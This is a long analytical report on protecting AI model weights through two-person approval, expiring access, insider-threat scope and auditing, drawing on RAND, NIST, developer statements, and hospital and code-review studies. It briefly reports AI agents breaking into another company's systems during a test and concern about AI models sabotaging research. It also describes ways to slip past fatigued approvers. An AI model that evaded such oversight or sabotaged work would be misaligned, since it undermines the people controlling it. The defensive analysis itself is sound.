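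In the draft, at least one of the two people who authorize an operation on the weights must be a custodian, someone vetted at the highest of five levels. Custodians fill out a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances. The company interviews them and their references, screens them again every 13 months, monitors their work intensively, and restricts what they may do after they leave. It screens staff at the lowest level every 18 months.

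In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues consider dual authorization particularly important because a private company's vetting has limits. A company can use only sources it can lawfully access, and they leave open whether that is enough against a capable state. If it isn't, the custodian requirement is less protective than it seems, because the second person has passed the same imperfect checks. It still forces an attacker to compromise one of a few closely watched people instead of any two employees. They suggest that companies may eventually need government help with vetting.

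The rules on physical presence resemble those for nuclear weapons. Computers with a network path to the protected models sit in "Red Zones", rooms shielded against eavesdropping, where two authorized people must be present at all times. Only custodians may enter without an escort. A custodian must continuously accompany everyone else, including people at the second-highest vetting level, and the company logs what they do. These rules add the live supervision that software approval usually lacks, but they take up two people's working time.

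RAND's SL3 rules let up to 50 engineers run any code they like in an isolated room. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues bans interactive programming near the weights, so the same engineers could run only tested and signed code. The stricter rule is suited to defending against a stronger attacker, who might recruit one of the 50.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft reserves human approval for operations on the weights. They expect AI models to write and run many research experiments themselves, and full human review of all that code would slow the work down. The draft therefore lets these experiments run without full review in confined environments with few privileges, outside the area that holds the weights. This seems sensible, because people who had to approve thousands of machine-written programs a day would soon stop reading them.

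Like RAND, the draft also uses hardware to limit how much data can leave the area where the weights are kept. It gives no figure and tells each developer to set the limit according to the size of its models. A developer could send out less data by summarizing results or removing the long working notes that a model writes before its answer. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant data centers, since these normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training.

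### NIST's control for dual authorization

The draft adapts a catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body. Control AC-3(2) covers dual authorization, which NIST also calls two-person control. As Thiergart and colleagues quote it, the control is one sentence that requires an organization to enforce dual authorization for commands or actions that the organization specifies.

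The blank lets both hospitals and weapons laboratories use the control, but a developer could meet it by requiring two people to delete a backup while letting one person export the weights. Thiergart and colleagues tell developers to emphasize operations on protected models and their encryption keys, but leave the exact list of actions to each developer. Anyone assessing a company's claim to follow AC-3(2) should therefore ask which actions are on its list.

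NIST requires two authorized individuals to approve an action before it can go ahead. Its explanation also advises organizations to consider rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. A requester who doesn't know who will approve next month's request cannot easily recruit an accomplice in advance.

Rotation partly conflicts with the other rules. If a developer has only four custodians, a thief knows that one of the four must take part in every operation. Adding custodians would make rotation more effective, but it would also give more people the most sensitive access and raise the cost of vetting. A developer could instead keep the number of custodians small and choose the other approver at random from a larger group for each request.

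NIST also warns organizations to consider the risk of dual authorization when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. For example, a plant operator should be able to close a valve in an emergency without waiting for a colleague's approval. For model weights, urgent actions rarely enable theft. Someone who notices data leaving a server needs to cut the connection at once, and one person can safely have that power because the worst result is an interruption. Protecting the public does not require exporting a model within minutes. A developer can therefore follow NIST's warning by exempting actions that stop or disconnect systems while keeping two-person approval for those that release weights.

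### Why approval protects ideas less well

All these rules assume that the valuable thing is a large file in a known place. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), studies what changes when a developer instead wants to protect algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. It draws on a workshop with 20 experts, ten of whom took part remotely in their own time, and identifies 44 ways to steal an insight.

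Approval requires a point that every request must pass through, such as the storage system that holds the weights. Insights such as training methods have no such point. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the same method may exist as code, in an internal document and in its developers' heads, and each form can leak separately. Requiring two people to approve access to the document would not stop an engineer from explaining the method at a conference. Workshop participants said that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

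Output limits fail for the same reason. At 400 KB an hour, the useful part of a one-terabyte model would take years to copy out, but 400 KB of plain text is more than 60,000 words. A complete training program of 30,000 lines, at about 40 characters a line, would take three hours, and a 100-word description of the central idea would take about six seconds.

Most of the new kinds of attack that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added to the earlier catalog do not involve an access request that an approver could refuse. They include questioning employees in casual conversation, approaching former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts rated several attacks, including the use of former employees, as feasible even for amateurs. Internal AI tools create another route, since a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal a restricted method to an employee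 who never requested access to it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore organize their recommendations around compartmentalization, dividing information so that few people know a complete method. This relies more on narrow roles than on approval. Someone who has never learned a method cannot reveal it, by accident or under pressure. Approval is still useful when someone wants to join a compartment, because a colleague can ask whether she needs the knowledge. The company can't undo the decision to admit her, so that decision deserves more care than granting four hours of access to a server.

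Compartments also restrict the discussion through which researchers improve methods, and the strictest levels would limit researchers' travel and communication as well as their access to computers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more here than it does for weights. They take no position on which insights should be compartmented. A stolen insight is harder to use than stolen weights, because the thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to turn it into a model. But a thief with those resources can apply it to every later model too.

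### How much the experts' agreement proves

RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2. Opinions varied more at SL3, where the caps and approval rules first appear. Some experts wanted slightly more security there and others slightly less. They disagreed fundamentally about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

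The experts also found it easier to agree on which measures belong at a level than on which ones provide the most protection. The panel supports having approval, output limits and a short access list together, but a developer that cannot build everything at once gets little guidance on which to build first or how much protection would remain if one were missing.

The three documents recommend similar measures, but the later two are not independent of the first. Thiergart and colleagues took their goal from RAND's framework, and at least three security executives, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, appear in the acknowledgments of both. Sella Nevo and Henry Bradley worked on both RAND reports. These connections don't make the advice wrong, but they make the agreement weaker evidence than three separate opinions would be.

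The evidence for the threats is better than the evidence for the remedies. RAND looked for real cases of each attack and found them for the vast majority, but it had no comparable record for the access rules, such as a comparison of thefts at organizations with 20 and with 200 authorized people. The caps of 100, 50 and 20 are therefore informed opinion, though they are reasonable starting points for a developer with no better figures. RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and Thiergart and colleagues call theirs a preliminary draft.

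## Company statements: what AI developers say they do

Anthropic and OpenAI have said that an employee needs someone else's approval to access model weights, and that this access expires. Neither has said how many people are eligible or how long access lasts. Google DeepMind has proposed similar limits, and other large developers have said less.

### Anthropic's statements since 2023

In July 2023, Anthropic called for two-party control of every system used to develop, train, host and deploy the most advanced models. Under this rule, nobody would have persistent access to critical production systems, and an employee who needed access would have to give a coworker a business reason. Anthropic said it was still putting the rule in place itself, and that even new developers without a large company's resources could adopt it too.

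In October 2024, Anthropic published a more detailed plan, which Anthropic (2026) reproduces in its history of the policy. The plan would replace persistent, high-privilege access to weights with temporary access that carries the fewest possible permissions. Researchers would get tools that did not expose the weights directly. Anthropic also planned to limit access to training techniques by role and to plant fake model weights as a trap for intruders. It described the whole plan as non-binding.

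The approval rule was in operation by May 2025, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for the protections it applies to models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An employee who needs the weights must confirm their identity with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also says it gives each role only the access it needs (least privilege), so it claims to use all three rules. It counts two-party authorization among more than 100 security controls.

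These statements leave out much of what determines how well approval works, such as who may approve, whether emergencies bypass the rule, and how many people can make a request. They also mention gaps, and Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as remaining work. It did not say whether any of the exceptions concerned access to weights, but even one that did might let someone copy a model without approval.

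Anthropic also requires additional reviews for some changes to the code repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure. It uses its AI model, Claude, to help review routine changes, including minor updates to changes that reviewers have already approved. This saves time, but a small edit after approval is a good place to hide something harmful. The safety of this arrangement depends on how much of the second review people still do, which Anthropic does not say.

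### Which commitments still stand

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 does not mention two-party control or expiring access. In it, Anthropic commits to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls", but warns that "specifics may change". The remaining commitment is to a level of protection, so Anthropic could drop its two-party approval rule if it judged that other measures were at least as robust.

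One argument for this flexibility is that a developer that moved its weights to an isolated network might need different rules from one that relied on software approval. But outsiders would have to trust Anthropic's judgment that the replacement was equally good, and they might learn of it late. Anthropic promises either to follow the practices described in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, or to report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report.

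The same version of the policy narrows access to fully unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic previously shared them with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, because some of the material is sensitive enough to need more compartmentalization as the company grows. These employees also provide a modest check, since one of them may notice if a report describes a control that does not exist.

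Anthropic keeps a separate roadmap of security goals, which it treats as public targets rather than hard commitments. As of October 19, 2026, it aimed to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027 and to use AI to search them for worrying behavior by human and AI insiders. Such monitoring could show what people do after an approver grants them access.

Anthropic also aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It shares the unredacted roadmap only with its full-time employees, board and oversight trust.

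According to the roadmap, Anthropic doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow down work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put little of this effort into the physical security that such environments would need.

### The insiders Anthropic leaves out

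The 2025 report classifies insiders by their access, not their skill. A "basic" insider has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. A "sophisticated" insider has persistent access or can request time-limited access. A junior engineer who can request access therefore counts as sophisticated. An employee who can request access but has no active grant seems to fit both definitions. The most sensible reading is that being able to request access is enough to make her sophisticated.

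On May 14, 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect against. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic activated ASL-3 the same month.

The exclusion weakens the standard's main promise, that Anthropic is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", because those attackers do not include the employees best placed to steal the weights. Two-party control applies to these employees and may well stop some of them, but Anthropic does not claim that its protections are sufficient against them. RAND's SL3, despite its similar name, is supposed to cover insiders.

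Approval is still relevant to the promise despite the exclusion, because criminal hackers and corporate spies remain in scope. An obvious way for them to reach the weights is to take over the account of someone who can request access. Anthropic emphasizes this case when explaining two-party control, which it says makes it less likely that compromising any one account will expose the weights.

Anthropic gives its reasons for the exclusion in the policy's change log. At ASL-3, it was concerned that many people would get to use a model without safeguards. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a method of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It also argued that the few employees capable of stealing the weights did not significantly affect the risk. For models that can do AI research, it was more concerned about sabotage by the models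 themselves.

The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable, because anyone with an internet connection can attempt one. The argument about the small number of employees is weaker. Having fewer potential thieves makes a theft less likely, but a single thief could publish the weights. Anyone with enough computing power could then run the model, and Anthropic could not take it back.

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it said it would keep improving its defenses against more sophisticated insiders. Under its current policy, once AI systems can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to have AI search the central records described in its roadmap for worrying behavior by insiders. For the same stage, the policy recommends that the whole industry go further and ensure that even malicious employees with the highest access gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. It says developers would probably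 have to prevent even the chief executive from getting around the rules on internal use. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own.

### Do cloud providers' staff count as insiders?

Anthropic's models also run in data centers that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its definition of a sophisticated insider refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which, read literally, might include people at those companies who can reach the machines. But Anthropic's policy in force in 2025 committed it to protecting against "corporate espionage teams". A cloud company's employee who stole Claude's weights could fit either description, and the standard covers only corporate espionage teams.

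This led to a public argument in late 2025 between an outside critic and members of Anthropic's staff. The critic claimed a cloud company's espionage team, with an executive's support, could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights. Since the policy covered corporate espionage, he concluded that Anthropic was probably violating it. He thought such a theft was unlikely, and his main concern was whether the written commitment meant anything.

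An Anthropic security executive replied that ASL-3 protections applied in all cloud environments without exception. According to the critic, the executive later said the May 2025 exclusion answered the objection. These replies are compatible, but the first means that the cloud machines are well protected, while the second means that the standard doesn't cover this kind of attacker.

A second Anthropic employee also began by saying that the scenario was out of scope. He said he had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights, and did not know why the definition was worded more broadly. On his reading, a technician who can touch a machine but has no permission to open the weights is still in scope. He thought Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but said he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

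The two readings exclude very different numbers of people. The critic guessed that the broad one covered 2,000 to 3,000 and that readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access. If each person had a 0.1% chance per year of turning malicious or losing control of their account, the chance of at least one such case in a given year would be about 10% among 100 people and 92% among 2,500. Far fewer than 2,500 people could extract the weights, so 92% is not an estimate of the risk of theft.

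Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff cannot read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited physical access have often defeated such protections. An outside test of the design is better evidence than a company's assurance, but it does not establish what a team with physical access could do.

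Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, such as role-based access, audit logs, insider-threat protections and "access approval controls for model deployments". It doesn't list time-limited access among them or say how it checks compliance, so neither side could prove its case from public documents. The critic is right that the wording is ambiguous, since an Anthropic employee read it differently from its literal meaning, but this isn't evidence that the protections in the cloud are weak.

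### OpenAI's AccessManager

OpenAI uses a service called AccessManager to control access to its research systems. According to the company's 2024 post *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, company policy determines who may approve each request, and the rules can be strict or flexible depending on the resource. Access to storage containing model weights requires multi-party approval. Access to sensitive resources expires after a set period unless someone renews it.

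The post does not specify whether "multi-party" means one approver besides the requester or several. Time-limited access would differ little from standing access if employees could keep renewing their own grants without another approval.

Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, a trade-press article about OpenAI's post, reports that infrastructure changes also need multi-party approval. It adds that OpenAI protects unreleased weights with private network connections, limits on outgoing traffic and undisclosed detection methods. The article relies on OpenAI's account, so it does not independently confirm that the controls work.

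In an undated job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Identity and Access Platform*, OpenAI says it wants the new manager to "replace broad standing privilege with risk-tiered access" and make emergency access exceptional. It also wants AI agents to have time-limited permissions for specific actions, without shared credentials. The wording suggests that some employees still had broad standing access when OpenAI wrote the advertisement, though not necessarily to weights. A company is likely to be more candid about unfinished work when hiring someone to do it than when reassuring the public.

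In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI says it immediately paused some uses of its most advanced models in its research clusters, including runs that could execute code. It also raised the security standards for the environments where it trains and tests models, at "great cost" and with delays to its research. These measures limit what AI systems can reach. OpenAI did not present them as changing how employees get approval to access weights or how long that access lasts.

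Anthropic doesn't announce such a change in its October roadmap either. It adds goals for the physical security of data centers and the security of the computing platform, and cites the growth of its own data centers, not an incident, as the reason.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

In April 2025, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that developers limit unilateral access to model weights. Their proposal is not evidence of who can access the weights of Google's Gemini models today.

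We found no first-hand statement from Microsoft, Meta or xAI about approval for access to model weights, when that access expires, or how many people have it. Microsoft sells a widely used system for time-limited access, but this does not show whether it applies the same rules to its own models' weights.

The table covers statements about access to model weights. "Not stated" means only that no public statement turned up. A developer may have a control and keep it confidential.

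| Developer | Date | Control stated | Resources covered | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Second person's approval, automatic expiry, least privilege. Number of people and length of grants not stated | Model weights | Audits of the initial design, penetration tests, certifications. Detailed findings not published |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | ASL-3 protections or equally robust ones. Approval and expiry not named | Models that need ASL-3 protections | External review of Risk Reports in some cases, and a roughly annual review of procedures |
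| OpenAI | 2024 | Multi-party approval, expiry unless renewed. Number of people and length of grants not stated | Research storage containing weights | No published findings turned up |
| Google DeepMind | April 2025 | Proposal to limit the number of people with unilateral access. Expiry and number of people not stated | Model weights | Not stated |
| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
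| Microsoft | Not stated | Not stated for its own models' weights | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The two detailed accounts are similar, which may mean that approval and time-limited access are becoming normal practice at large developers. But the table can't show what a typical developer does, because companies decide what to publish, and those with the strongest controls have the most reason to describe them.

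### An outside estimate

Thiergart (2025) judged in *Security*, a talk given on May 30, that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. A few of the most advanced might have begun work on SL4, while some were still at a much lower level. She said that these were her own estimates and that nobody had stated the levels publicly.

Thiergart was in a good position to make the estimate because she co-led the SL5 Task Force, which brought together about 40 people from across the industry. She did not rate individual companies or explain the basis for each level, so outsiders cannot check her estimate. SL3 is the lowest level at which RAND calls for multi-party authorization. If her estimate was right, many developers were probably still introducing multi-party authorization in mid-2025, two years after Anthropic had called for it.

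She also said developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, a practice she expected them to reduce. A developer could therefore truthfully say that access to its storage requires two people's approval even if an employee has a copy of the weights at home.

### What an auditor would need to see

A company's description of a control does not show how often people bypass it, whether approvers read the requests, or whether access ends on time. The company may not know either, so even an honest statement can be wrong. For example, an engineer might set up an exception during an outage, forget about it, and never report it.

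Anthropic (2024) set a good standard for checking its own claims. It expected independent experts to validate its threat analysis, auditors to test a sample of its controls in operation, and skilled mock attackers to look for ways in. By May 2025, outside auditors had examined the initial design and suggested important improvements. Anthropic also held several security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2, for which auditors test whether controls worked over a period of time. But the public cannot tell from the existence of a certificate whether the auditors tested access to weights.

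Under Anthropic's current policy, external reviewers read an almost unredacted Risk Report and publish their opinion of its reasoning. They cannot have a financial interest in the company, and an oversight trust that is separate from management must approve them. Anthropic has to commission such a review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that can automate AI research. Another outside firm checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether the outcomes were good. Neither review has to include an attempt to open the weights without approval.

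To test the approval rule, an auditor would do best to sample the storage systems' records, which show each time someone reads or copies the weights, and check that each access had a valid approval. The approval system records only the requests that went through it, and those may all be valid even if someone bypassed it. The developer also has to provide a complete list of where copies exist, including partners' data centers and researchers' laptops, and the auditor has to search for copies missing from the list.

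The sample also has to be large. Suppose 2% of a year's accesses had no valid approval. A random sample of 60 would contain none of them 30% of the time, and a sample of 150 would contain none 5% of the time. A thief needs to copy the model only once, and random sampling would almost certainly miss that copy, so the auditor should examine every transfer large enough to contain a substantial part of a model.

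To judge the approvers, the auditor needs the refused requests, the approved requests and the time each decision took. If approvers accepted 2,000 requests in a year, refused none and usually answered within ten seconds, they probably did not read the requests. The auditor could then submit some bad requests unannounced. It would also help to know whether two colleagues always approve each other's requests.

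Expiry is easier to test. The auditor can obtain a short access grant, start a large transfer of dummy data and check whether the transfer stops when the grant ends. The auditor should also see who has access, who is eligible to request it and who can change the approval rule. For every open exception, the auditor should see how long it has been open and who is responsible for closing it.

Anthropic says that it withholds some details to avoid helping attackers. This is a good reason not to publish network plans or the names of approvers, but a weaker one for withholding the number of people who can request a copy of the weights, the maximum length of an access grant or the number of open exceptions. An auditor could verify these figures in confidence, and the developer could publish them every year.

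## Experiments and workplace data on approvers and permissions

No published study appears to have tested whether requiring a second person's approval prevents theft of model weights. Too few thefts are known to compare companies that have this rule with those without it, and a developer that tested its own approvers would have good reason to keep the results secret. Recommendations are therefore not based on measured effects. For example, Shah and colleagues advise developers to give people access to weights only while they need it, but do not estimate how much theft this would prevent.

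The closest substitutes for direct evidence come from hospitals and software companies, where a second person checks a colleague's work before it takes effect and researchers can count the mistakes that get through. But the second person's task is easier there. A nurse checking a dose can compare it with a written prescription, and a programmer reviewing a code change usually has the flawed code in front of them. Someone approving a copy of a model has to judge whether the stated purpose is true and can't see what will happen to the copy.

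Most mistakes in hospitals and code are accidents that nobody has tried to disguise. An approver who misses these would probably miss a thief's carefully written request at least as often. Approval systems can be harder to skip than a busy nurse's checks, though, because software can refuse to release a file until a second person responds.

### Double-checking in hospitals

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) searched five databases and found 13 studies of this practice. They rated only three as good. One of these found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no significant difference, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 measured whether patients came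 to less harm. Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors.

In the good-quality study that favored double-checking, observers watched nurses in a Finnish hospital give 1,058 doses of medication. The odds of an error were 56% lower when a second nurse had checked the dose. Double-checking was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the doses may explain part of the gap.

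The study without a significant result is closer to a test of approvers, because the researchers planted the errors. They randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to treat a simulated patient with a drug that required a double check or one that did not. Under the double-check rule, 33% noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% under single-checking, and 100% noticed a wrong drug, compared with 54%. Both differences are large, but with so few pairs the difference for doses could be due to chance. The two groups also handled different drugs, and nurses may be more careful with insulin, which required the double check, whatever the rule.

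Even under the double-check rule, two-thirds of the wrong doses got through. If approvers behave similarly, they will be better at catching a request that names the wrong model than one that asks for eight hours when two would be enough. Software can compare durations and file sizes with past requests, so it makes sense to have it check those while approvers judge the purpose of the request.

An observational study suggests why a double-checking rule may achieve little. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2020), trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors.

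Westbrook and colleagues distinguished two ways to double-check. In an independent check, the second nurse reaches her own answer without knowing the first nurse's. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for instance by reading out the dose she has calculated. Hospital policy called for independent checks, but nurses almost never did them:

| Check on the 3,563 doses that required one | Doses | Share |
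|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

For these doses, double-checking made no significant difference to the number or potential severity of errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. This is evidence against primed checks, but the study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether those work.

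Double-checking was optional for another 1,577 doses, mostly of medicines that the hospital considered less risky, and nurses chose to do it for 416 of them. Here it was associated with fewer errors, with 29 per 100 double-checked doses and 37 per 100 others, according to PCHSS's *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*, a news article from Westbrook's research center. This may be because nurses asked for a second opinion when they had real doubts, and both nurses then paid attention. But the nurses who chose to double-check may also have been more careful in general, or had more time that day.

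Checks become primed partly because nurses lack time. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* used observation and interviews to study children's units where two nurses had to sign for each medicine. It found that primed checking had developed as a way to get both signatures, and it describes the process as "performative at best". Some nurses also thought the second check was unnecessary because they knew the patient and the medicine. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

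That reasoning is usually correct, but a thief can exploit it. A researcher could file the same harmless request every week until her colleague stops reading it, and then change the destination. Software can counter this by showing the approver what differs from the last request, or by approving exact repeats automatically so that people see only new or changed requests.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip checks or fail to do them independently. The causes included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, the lack of a second nurse, and a belief that the check was unnecessary. Reminders, training with feedback, and barcode systems that record each check all seemed to help, but few studies had evaluated them well. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a record of a completed check does not mean that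 the second nurse thought independently, a limitation that approval logs share.

Seniority can also weaken a check. Koyama and colleagues note that a junior nurse may not correct a senior one, and that researchers saw this happen in the simulation. This supports the earlier concern that engineers may hesitate to refuse a manager's request.

Checks seem weakest in emergencies. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step without noticing the error. This is another reason to keep emergency roles from reading or exporting weights, since a second person's approval during an outage may offer very little protection.

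The Institute for Safe Medication Practices disputed the pessimistic reading of this research. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, it agreed that good studies were lacking but argued that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. That is fair, because most of the research tested something weaker than an independent check. Still, the nurses in Westbrook's study had a clear written policy and ignored its central requirement 99% of the time, so a developer can't rely on a written requirement alone to make approvals independent.

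### Reviewers who look for security flaws

Experiments on code review come closer to the work of AI developers, and some of them report how many planted flaws reviewers find.

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 volunteers to review about 140 lines of code online. Of the volunteers, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The code managed employees' vacations and contained one of two security flaws, both caused by accepting a user's input without checking it.

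The first flaw was an SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the program runs them. Many programmers learn to recognize this textbook example. The second flaw let a user gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative number. It was just as visible in the code and as easy to fix, but reviewers had no familiar pattern to look for.

Braz and colleagues did not mention security to the participants at first. After the review, they told them that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what it was, and let those who had missed it look again.

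| Flaw | Reviewers | Found it at first | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked number | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues write that reviewers were initially seven times more likely to find the SQL injection, but that figure is an odds ratio. The probability of finding it was about three times as high.

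These miss rates are far above the 10% used in the earlier calculations. If two reviewers worked independently and each missed the SQL injection 35% of the time, both would miss it 12% of the time. Both would miss the unchecked number 62% of the time, and it would take ten such reviewers to get that below 10%. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites an earlier conclusion that manual review could be expensive and impractical because finding a flaw takes several reviewers.

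Access requests may differ in a similar way. A request to copy weights to an unknown outside server resembles the textbook flaw, while a request for an unusually large set of gradients, from which someone could work out the weights, resembles the unchecked number. Approvers probably need to see examples of the second kind before they can recognize one.

The volunteers may have tried less hard than they would at work. They did not know the code, and their reward was a five-dollar donation to charity. Only about half found an ordinary bug that Braz and colleagues had also planted. But finding that bug did not predict finding the security flaw, so low effort is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Years of professional experience did not predict finding the flaw either. Volunteers who often reviewed code, or who thought about security when writing their own, did better.

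Many of those who succeeded only after the warning said they had been looking for something else. One had been checking "mainly for good programming practices". This suggests that some reviewers have the necessary knowledge but need a reason to use it.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether instructions and checklists help reviewers find security flaws in code. Of the 150 participants, 65% reviewed code every day. One group received no special instructions, and a second was told to focus on security. The third and fourth groups got the same security instruction plus a checklist, which was general for the third group and short and written for the code under review for the fourth. The planted flaws were an error message that revealed sensitive information and an outdated encryption method.

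Braz and colleagues report that reviewers told in one sentence to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect the flaws. This figure may again be a ratio of odds, in which case the instruction would raise a 10% chance of finding a flaw to about 47% rather than 80%, still a large increase. Neither checklist improved the result significantly.

The 2022 paper describes an experiment by Naiakshina and colleagues that gave a similar result for people who write code. Of 20 students asked to build a login system without any mention of security, none stored the passwords securely. Of 20 asked for a secure solution, 12 took at least some precautions.

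The effect may shrink with repetition. Each participant saw the instruction once, in a short experiment, but an approver who sees the same instruction on every request may soon stop noticing it. A system could vary the instruction or show it only for the riskiest requests.

Even reviewers who know they are looking for security flaws miss many of them. In an earlier experiment, which both papers by Braz and colleagues cite, researchers hired 30 developers to search a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily better. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. This suggests that people who approve access requests more strictly may refuse more legitimate requests as well as more bad ones.

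Evidence from real projects is mixed. Thompson and Wagner, cited in the 2021 paper by Braz and colleagues, examined more than 3,000 open-source projects and concluded that code review reduces security bugs. Other research on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, found that only about 1% of reviewers' comments concerned possible security flaws. Both findings can be true, because a few comments may catch the worst bugs. But ordinary review may miss a deliberate attack, because reviewers give most of their attention to other things.

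### When requests grow faster than reviewers

A careful reviewer can become careless if the workload doubles. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that wait for review, from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company had labeled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

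The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
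| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests tripled. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so their number grew about ninefold. The number with a human comment also grew, by roughly two-thirds, so people did not review less overall. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month before and after, but silent approvals per reviewer doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review and to have approved the rest without comment.

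This looks like approval fatigue, in which people who face too many requests stop examining them. The data can't confirm it, because a reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully. AI-written changes also received about 9% more human comments than other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month, which is hard to explain if reviewers had stopped examining changes.

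The quality of the software did not collapse either. The share of changes made to undo earlier ones declined slightly, and He and colleagues found no sudden increase in follow-up bug fixes. This is some reassurance about accidents but almost none about theft, because a hidden line of code that copies data to an outside server breaks nothing, so nobody would have a reason to undo it.

This evidence comes from one company where conditions favored AI use, with no limit on spending for AI tools and many new code repositories. He and colleagues describe the trends in review without claiming that AI adoption alone caused them. But the same pressure on reviewers arises wherever AI lets people produce work faster than others can check it. AI developers are especially exposed because they use AI heavily in their own research and their agents can file access requests as well as write code.

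This company chose AI reviewers to keep up. He and colleagues caution that researchers are only beginning to evaluate such tools, and their data do not show what share of planted flaws the AI reviewers would have caught. Until someone measures how well AI reviewers catch attacks, and not just ordinary bugs, they are better used to warn human approvers than to replace them. This matters most for code that guards the weights. If an AI can count as the "one reviewer" a rule requires, a second person may no longer check the code, even though no one decided to drop that safeguard.

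He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review and monitoring how much code people no longer read. A developer could apply this to access requests by listing the few kinds that always need a person, such as any export of weights, and automating the rest. If every request needs a person, tired approvers are left to decide which ones to approve without reading.

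### What a high approval rate means

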